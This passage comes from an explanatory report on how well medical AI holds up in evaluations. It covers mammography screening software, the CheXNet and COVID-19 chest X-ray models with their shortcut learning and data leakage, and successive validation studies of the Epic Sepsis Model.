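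The old software had already achieved something close to this tie. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Fiona Gilbert and colleagues reported a trial of 31,057 women in England. Most mammograms went both to a pair of radiologists and to a single radiologist with CAD. The pairs found 199 of 227 cancers, and the single readers with CAD found 198. The single readers recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%.

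That trial appeared a year after Fenton's study and helped CAD's reputation much less than Fenton's study had hurt it. A Swedish review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012), found the evidence insufficient to answer that question. The common opinion that CAD was useless was therefore well founded for the way Americans used it, but somewhat too harsh for the way Europeans might have used it.

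AI-STREAM, a South Korean study published in 2025, tested newer software in the role that computer-aided detection once had in the United States, assisting a radiologist who reads mammograms alone. The study included 24,543 women, and one radiologist read each woman's mammograms, first without AI and then with it.

| | Software added to one radiologist | Software replacing second readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
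| Older CAD | US clinics: no clear gain | England: equal detection, slightly more recalls |
| Newer AI | South Korea: 5.7 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without AI | Sweden: 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without AI |

The newer software did better than the older in both roles, so the improvement in MASAI probably isn't due to the change of role alone. But the comparison is loose because the countries, X-ray equipment and study designs differ. The Korean design also has a weakness that favoured CAD in some early studies. Radiologists who know they will look again with software may take less care over the first look, which makes the software appear to add more than it does.

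MASAI also does not show which part of its procedure found the extra cancers. The trial tested the risk scores, the marks, the second reading of high-risk cases and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1% together. A hospital that used only Transpara's marks would be using the program in a way the trial did not test. American clinics are in a similar position because they have no routine second reading to eliminate. Two of the three US radiologists whom Hall interviewed about MASAI raised this point, and one of them, Amy Patel of the University of Kansas, called for American studies with single readers.

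## Chest X-ray models: pneumonia and COVID-19

Doctors order about 2 billion chest X-rays a year, more than any other kind of scan, and much of the world has too few radiologists to read them. In November 2017, a team at Stanford University announced CheXNet, a neural network that it said could detect pneumonia better than practising radiologists. The claim spread widely, but within a year other researchers showed that a network of the same design could raise its score by recognising which hospital an image came from. In 2020, many teams built COVID-19 detectors with the same kind of flaw.

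A high score on these public image collections is now considered weak evidence that a model can detect disease. This revised view has held up well, but it does not apply to all imaging AI.

### How CheXNet beat four radiologists

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a 121-layer network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. The Stanford team trained it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels came from a program that searched the original written reports for signs of 14 conditions, not from doctors labelling the images for the purpose. The team counted an image as positive if the program had labelled it pneumonia, and as negative otherwise.

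Oakden-Rayner, of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, later examined a sample of the images for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) and found that the labels often did not match them. The labels' positive predictive value, here the share of labelled images that really showed the condition, was "typically quite low". The team that built the collection had been more cautious than many of its users, writing in *ChestX-ray8* (2017) that building fully automated, high-precision diagnosis systems "remains a strenuous task".

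For the comparison with people, Rajpurkar and colleagues did not rely on the extracted labels. Four Stanford radiologists, with between 4 and 28 years of experience, read 420 images without any information about the patients. The team had no separate record of who really had pneumonia, so it scored each reader against the others. Its measure was the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

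The team scored each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet, and CheXNet against all four radiologists. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387. The difference was barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.084. One radiologist scored 0.442, slightly above CheXNet.

The test measured agreement between readers, because swapping which reader's answers count as the truth swaps PPV and sensitivity but leaves the F1 score unchanged. The published averages imply that two radiologists agreed at an F1 of about 0.37, so CheXNet agreed with the radiologists somewhat more than they agreed among themselves. That was impressive for a program, but it does not show that CheXNet was right more often about who had pneumonia. A reader whose opinions are close to the average will score well on this measure even when the average opinion is wrong.

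Stanford's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), left out most of these details. BigDATAwire's *AI Excels at Detecting Pneumonia in X-Rays* (2017) added pneumonia detection to the things that AI is "now better at than humans". But doctors also use symptoms and medical history to diagnose pneumonia, and the radiologists in the test had neither. They also had no side view, which Rajpurkar and colleagues said up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require. Mousa's otherwise sceptical article, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, still repeats the claim as fact in its opening sentence.

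### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

CheXNet seemed to confirm an already famous forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who had revived neural networks in the 1980s, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. In remarks quoted by Inside Story, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Gans, who was there, recalls no pushback from the two other AI researchers on stage.

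Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists in active practice, according to an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Employers had 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. Mousa reports that diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

One reason is demand, since radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Another is that reading images is only part of the job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that found staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, although many radiologists now work remotely and may spend more. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid also pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

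These figures count heavily against the advice to stop training radiologists. They are much weaker evidence about whether software can read images as well as people, because the payment rules would protect radiologists' jobs even if it could. Hinton said in 2025 that his forecast had been about image analysis alone. Knowable Magazine accepts his account and writes that AI now "matches or exceeds" radiologists' performance. That may be true of some tasks, but the evidence on chest X-rays is a good reason to check how each comparison was made.

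### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

The first large test of a CheXNet-style model at other hospitals came from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They rebuilt the network and used 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. All the scores below are AUROCs on images that the networks had not seen in training:

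| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained at one hospital did moderately worse at the other. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

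The network trained on images from both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. It was no better than the other networks at finding pneumonia within either hospital.

The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose a test contains 4,000 images from two hospitals:

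| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 300 | 30 | 330 |
| No pneumonia | 700 | 2,970 | 3,670 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

A model could ignore the lungs and give every image from hospital A a high score and every image from hospital B a low one. Its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half. In about 74% of such pairs, the pneumonia image comes from A and the other from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both images come from the same hospital and tie. In the remaining 2% or so, the model ranks them the wrong way round. The AUROC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.25/2, or 0.86.

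Within either hospital, the same model gives everyone an identical score, so its AUROC is 0.5. When Zech and colleagues ranked their real test images by hospital alone, the AUROC was 0.861.

A network can do this only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

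Researchers call this problem shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its data but not reliably elsewhere. Testing on held-out images from the same dataset does not expose the shortcut, because it works on those images too.

The most convincing evidence came from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the network's score rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

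Training a separate model for each hospital may not solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish every emergency department image from every ward image. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

Some shortcuts also work at every hospital but are useless to a doctor. Many X-rays of a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, show the chest tube that doctors have already inserted to treat it. A network that learns to detect the tube will score well but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The CheXNet paper includes a patient with a chest tube among its examples of correctly detected pneumothorax.

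The results from Zech and colleagues show that a network like Stanford's might help little in practice. When they set the threshold for the NIH-trained version to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at the NIH, it also flagged 75% of the patients without a pneumonia label. Of all the patients it flagged, 1.5% had a pneumonia label, barely above the base rate of 1.2%. Zech and colleagues did not test Stanford's own trained model, so their results do not directly refute the comparison with radiologists.

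Researchers can remove a shortcut once they know about it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained so that its predictions did not depend on whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand, so a model can use the view as a clue to the diagnosis. The adjusted model did better than a standard one on X-rays from hospitals not used in training, but the method only works if researchers already suspect the right shortcut.

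### COVID-19 and the worst possible data

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce, but almost every hospital had an X-ray machine. Researchers quickly published models that detected the disease in chest X-rays, with reported accuracies as high as 99%. Hospitals had released few COVID-19 images, so many teams used whatever they could find and added X-rays of healthy people or pneumonia patients from older collections.

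This is like the two-hospital example if every patient in hospital A had the disease and no patient in hospital B did. A model that could only recognise which hospital an X-ray came from would then score a perfect 1.0.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested what models learn from such data by training networks in the same way as the published ones. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from a public collection that volunteers had assembled from journal figures and websites, and the negative images came from ChestX-ray14. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

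DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts by mapping the image regions that most affected each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows that journals had added to figures, and the edges of the image. The team tested these clues by editing the images. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions much more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image made the networks more likely to predict COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the two sources.

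The team also trained networks on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative images came from the same region, and found a similar drop in performance on outside data. The drop persisted when the team tried simpler networks and stricter labels.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that even external validation can fail to reveal a shortcut. Their networks relied partly on patient positioning, which differed between COVID-19 and other images in both data sets, so this shortcut probably contributed to performance on the external data too. They concluded that only a minority of that performance reflected real signs of COVID-19.

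Researchers from the universities of Cambridge and Manchester found much wider problems in a review published in March 2021. They searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. Of 320 relevant papers, only 62 documented their methods well enough for detailed review, and the reviewers judged none of the models in those 62 to be of potential clinical use. Among the faults were these:

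- Teams merged public collections that already contained some of the same images, so an image could end up in both the training and the test data. VentureBeat reported the reviewers' name for these collections, "Frankenstein" data sets. One paper's supposedly external test set included the images it had used for training.
- Sixteen papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as their comparison group, often without mentioning the children's ages. A model could do well on such data by telling adults from children.
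- Anyone could upload images to some of the public collections, so nobody could be sure that the patients labelled as having COVID-19 really had it.
- Forty-eight papers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data.
- Many studies had few COVID-19 patients, and most did not publish their code.

Some of the 62 models may have learned something useful, and the review does not show that all of them would have failed in a hospital. But the published tests were not enough to identify the useful models, so a hospital would have had no good reason to rely on any of them.

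### Leakage in other fields

Duplicated images caused a simple form of leakage, in which some test images were also in the training data. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected 20 reviews and critiques from 17 fields, which together had found similar errors in 329 papers. The errors affected all 30 papers in a review of computer security research, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and 11 of 58 in software engineering.

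These numbers do not show how common leakage is in science. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that reported errors, so fields where no one had reported any do not appear. Their total also includes all 62 papers from the COVID-19 review, which they list as Roberts et al. (2021). That review criticised the papers for many reasons besides leakage, including small samples and poor documentation. Even without those 62, the survey has 267 flawed papers from fields as different as genomics and satellite imaging, which is too many to blame on the rush of a pandemic.

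Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction themselves. Several papers in that field had reported that complex machine learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every one of these results depended on leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers. They propose that researchers fill in a standard form explaining why each kind of leakage is absent, which would at least give reviewers something specific to check.

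### How far the revised verdict reaches

Later work mostly supports the criticism of the early COVID-19 data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes tests with networks built to detect specific shortcuts. Image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful curation therefore seems to help, though a data set without these two shortcuts can still contain others.

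More careful studies have also reported much lower scores. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from a single institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer period of the pandemic. The AUROC of 0.67 is probably a better guide to what an X-ray alone can reveal about COVID-19 than the early claims of 99% accuracy.

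Claims of the old kind still appear. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images*, published in September 2025, reports that a model found more than 98% of cases in cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one collection into training and test images. The collection covered 87,231 patients from 19 countries. But a model can still learn a shortcut from a large collection if the positive and negative images differ in some way besides the disease, and cross-validation does not expose the shortcut if the same difference appears in every split.

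These findings come from particular data sets and ways of testing, mostly on stored images, and do not show that neural networks cannot read chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could learn real changes in the lungs as well as shortcuts. In Zech and colleagues' main comparison, the network trained at two hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana, but there were so few cases there that this is only weak evidence that more varied training data helps.

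The verdict also does not apply to other kinds of imaging. The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI and counted the cancers that doctors then diagnosed, so a program could not have succeeded by recognising which hospital an image came from. The chest X-ray studies above measured only how well software classified images. None followed patients to see whether doctors who used the software made better decisions.

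People also apply good results to uses that the trials didn't test. In 2026 AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quoted Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". According to the article, health system leaders who argue this way point to AI's improved performance in screening mammography. But in the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, and only one program was tested, for one disease. A hospital that wants software to read chest X-rays without a radiologist would need a trial of that use.

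## The Epic Sepsis Model: hospital alerts

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and delay is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague and shared with many other illnesses, and no single test is enough to diagnose sepsis.

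A few hours' warning of sepsis could save lives. From about 2018, hundreds of US hospitals got a warning system from Epic Systems, whose software stores patients' medical records. The Epic Sepsis Model gave each patient a risk score, updated it several times an hour and alerted staff when it rose too high. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and it became a standard example of medical AI that fails in use. Epic has since released a second version that predicts sepsis much better but still raises many false alarms.

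### How the model reached hospitals

Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It used logistic regression, multiplying each input by a fixed weight, adding the results and converting the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures.

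The model spread easily because it came with software that hospitals already had. By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic. Healthcare Innovation reported that record-system companies had largely met the demand for early warnings, since they could display the warnings where clinicians already worked. Hospitals also had reason to want help because federal agencies judge them on sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in an information sheet for customers.

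There was little other evidence. Bennett, Russell and colleagues tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado for a 2019 preprint, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, which had a co-author from Epic. The model's AUROC was 0.73, against 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But it typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Some of the delay may have occurred because the model did not yet run in the emergency departments, but late alerts later proved to be its most serious problem.

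### The 2021 Michigan study

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had not used Michigan's data to build the model, so this was an external validation. The team counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

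Michigan's staff received an alert when a patient's score reached 6. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, the results at that threshold were roughly these:

| | Per 1,000 hospitalisations |
| --- | --- |
| Patient had sepsis | 66 |
| Model raised an alert | 181 |
| Alert, and the patient had sepsis | 22 |
| Alert, but no sepsis | 159 |
| Sepsis, but no alert | 44 |
| Alert, sepsis, and no timely antibiotics | 5 |

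The model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

The last row of the table is probably the most important. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. The model flagged a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time in only five of every 1,000 hospitalisations. These were the patients an alert was most likely to help, and the model flagged about 38 patients for each one of them.

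Some reporters misread the main figure. TechTarget wrote that the model identified people at risk of sepsis "just 63 percent of the time". The 63% is how often the model gave the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis when compared with a patient without it. At Michigan's threshold the model identified 33% of sepsis cases, so the misreading made its detection rate look almost twice as high as it was.

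### Epic's two replies about thresholds

Epic objected that the Michigan team had picked a low threshold. The company said in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that such a threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one, with fewer false alarms.

A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases missed at the threshold of 6. Michigan's hospital committee had chosen that threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The AUROC of 0.63 summarises performance across all thresholds, so a different choice could not have improved it.

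In 2023 Epic faced the opposite complaint. TechTarget reported on a study that used 2019 and 2020 data from five hospitals and found that the model warned later and missed more cases than two older checklists, SIRS and SOFA. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most customers did, and that a lower one would give more timely alerts. Both of Epic's replies are correct about the effect of changing the threshold, but the higher threshold in the first would delay alerts and the lower one in the second would produce more false alerts. Reducing both problems would require a model that ranked patients by risk more accurately.

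### Who has sepsis, and when it starts

Singh had a different explanation for the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. He did not think Epic had miscalculated, but he objected that billing practices vary between hospitals, and that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Hospitals buy warning systems to find cases that clinicians have not yet recognised.

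The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead, but there are several sets of these, and they disagree about who has sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three to the same 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston. They tested the second version of Epic's model, and set thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
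| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row shows results for the same model and patients. The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its PPV is highest under Sepsis-3. Fewer than half as many visits count as sepsis under SEP-1 as under Sepsis-3, so more of the model's alerts count as false.

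The definition of sepsis also explains much of the difference between the early results from Colorado and Michigan. In Colorado, Bennett and colleagues reported a PPV of 44%, compared with 12% in Michigan. They identified sepsis using billing codes and found it in 18% of hospitalisations, compared with 7% in Michigan. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the model's PPV in Colorado would have been about 20% if only 7% of hospitalisations had involved sepsis.

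The time window matters just as much. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, tested the model's first version on 145,885 visits. It raised an alert at some point for 41% of the patients with sepsis, but its sensitivity was 15% when the researchers counted only sepsis within six hours. The second figure matters more to a hospital deciding which patients need attention in the next few hours.

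### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the model could warn doctors of anything they did not already suspect. They suspected a form of leakage, in which information from the doctors themselves reaches the model. It works like this:

1. A doctor sees a patient who looks unwell and suspects a serious infection.
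2. The doctor orders a lactate test, a blood culture or antibiotics, and the order goes into the patient's record.
3. Within 20 minutes the model recalculates its score from the updated record. Antibiotics are among its inputs, and many of the patients with sepsis in its training data had received them, so the score goes up.
4. Some time later, the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis.
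5. An evaluator sees a high score before the criteria were met and counts it as a successful early prediction, though the doctor had acted first.

In 85% of the Michigan hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments, or intravenous fluids, before the patient met the criteria. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point.

A crude example shows how well a program could identify sepsis from these orders alone, without any information about the patient's body. If it flagged every patient for whom a doctor had placed such an order, it would catch 85% of those with sepsis. If doctors also placed such orders for 30% of other patients, a figure invented for this example, the program's AUROC would be (0.85 + 0.70)/2, or about 0.78.

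Kamran and colleagues tested the first version of the model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took each patient's highest score, but varied how late in the stay a score could still count:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
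| Only before the criteria and before any relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model is no better than chance. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so a hospital that picked patients at random would have had the same PPV. Orders for blood cultures seemed to give the model the most information. The AUROC was 0.53 when the team excluded only scores from after a culture order, and 0.61 when it excluded only scores from after an order for fluids.

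The university's announcement, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), attributes the result to the leak. That is probably only part of the explanation, because prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria.

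To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first order, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. Taken at face value, more than half of the fall in Epic's AUROC came from having to predict earlier, and the rest from losing the information in doctors' orders.

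The comparison also probably made Epic's model look a little worse than it was. In the middle row, a patient's scores count only until they meet the criteria for sepsis. Half of the patients with sepsis met them within five hours, but the scores of patients without sepsis count for the whole stay, typically 86 hours. This gave the patients without sepsis more chances to get a high score by accident. Even so, the model could not give doctors an early warning.

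### Why the same model did better at some hospitals

In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared how the model's first version performed at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54, close to chance, to 0.72.

The model did worse at hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Its AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with sepsis rates of 4.0% and 4.8%. The pattern was not perfect, since the model scored 0.70 at a hospital with a rate of 8.2% and only 0.60 at one with 6.5%.

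A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUROC, but the researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in very sick patients. Someone having chemotherapy may have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood results without sepsis, while the same signs stand out in a healthier population. If they are right, the model was least useful at the hospitals where sepsis was most common.

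### The second version

Epic began work on version 2 of the model in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records, which should reduce the distribution shift between the hospitals that supplied Epic's data and the ones that use the model.

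The best test so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong had led the 2021 study, and Singh took part in both, so some of the first version's best-known critics were now testing its successor. They followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

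| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

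The second row is the most encouraging. Version 2 performs almost as well when the researchers exclude scores generated after clinicians first acted, so it does not seem to depend on clinicians' suspicions as the first version did.

Copying another hospital's settings is risky, because the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. The model did better at the sites that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two large referral centres, much as Lyons and colleagues had found for version 1.

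The last row needs explanation. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count is not yet available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. In practice, the model would have given no usable warning for these patients. Counting them as missed cases lowers its sensitivity in Michigan from 60% to 42%.

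Most alerts are still wrong. In Michigan, the model would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients in the test, 25 of them correctly. It flagged about as many in 2021, but the flagged patients now include 60% of the counted cases instead of 33%. At MetroHealth it would flag only about 50 of every 1,000, about 11 of them correctly. Fewer alerts are correct if sepsis must begin within 12 hours. Staff would then have to respond to between 21 and 35 high scores to find one case. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

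Kamran and colleagues cite a suggestion that a PPV of about 60% reasonably balances useful warnings against alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alarms that are usually false. Dutta and colleagues never got a PPV above 50% from version 2, even at thresholds that few patients reached. But the right PPV depends on what staff have to do when they get an alert. Five quick bedside checks for each real case may be worth the time, but five unnecessary courses of antibiotics would be much harder to justify.

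### Whether the new reference standard favours the model

The 2026 results also have a weakness. Sepsis-3, the definition Wong and colleagues used, counts a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model flags a real case that nobody treats, the evaluator records a false alarm. If an alert persuades a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, that patient may count as a case because of the alert, which would raise the model's measured accuracy.

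Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk but thought it was limited, because the hospitals recorded no more sepsis after introducing the new model than before. The results from Dutta and colleagues are more reassuring, because they ran version 2 without showing clinicians the scores and still found an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3.

Their evidence on leakage is weaker than they suggest. They report that accuracy did not fall significantly when they excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. But for two of their three definitions of sepsis, they set its start at the earliest qualifying event, which could itself be the order for a culture or antibiotics, so excluding scores from after those orders would remove very little. When they used the first lactate order as the cut-off instead, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That fall may not be due to leakage either, because if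 the comparison included only patients who had a lactate order, they would have been sicker and more alike. The test by Wong and colleagues is the stronger evidence that version 2 can identify patients before doctors act.

### Three studies out of 22

Patel, Crusco and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, combined independent tests of Epic's predictive models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026). They reported a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, well below Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Most of the review's 22 studies test other Epic products, such as a model that predicts missed appointments. Only three concern sepsis, and all three tested version 1 of the sepsis model.

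An Epic spokesperson made this objection in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that the review largely covered first-generation models and that an independent study had since validated the current one at four health systems. The objection is correct and applies fully to sepsis. But Wong and colleagues, whose study Epic cited, also warned of low PPV and a high alert burden.

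The pooled figure is also less reliable than three studies with more than 900,000 patients would suggest. Two of the three, the Michigan studies of 2021 and 2024, cover the same hospital in overlapping periods, so they must share many patients. Patel and colleagues used the 2024 study's AUROC of 0.62, which was calculated from scores before patients met the sepsis criteria, but they could have chosen 0.87 or 0.47 from the same paper.

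The version matters more than anything else in comparing the published results:

| Study | Version | Patients from | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bennett and colleagues | 1 | 2017 | 0.73 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 2018–19 | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | 2018–20 | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Nine hospitals, 2023 | 1 | 2020–22 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 2023–25 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 2023–25 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
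| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 2024 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

The two rows for Wong and colleagues are the fairest comparison, because both versions scored the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, and the range of PPVs rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. Version 1 also did better in this study than its reputation, presumably because the patients and the definition of sepsis were different. Comparing the 0.63 from 2021 with the 0.92 from MetroHealth would overstate the effect of the redesign.

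People often cite these numbers without saying which version of the model they describe. In 2026 Mondal and Bhardwaj wrote that the "widely deployed" model missed 67% of cases and wrongly raised alerts for 18% of patients. They did not mention that these figures were for version 1, and the 18% includes correct alerts. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1, so the older findings are still relevant to their patients.

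### Sepsis Watch

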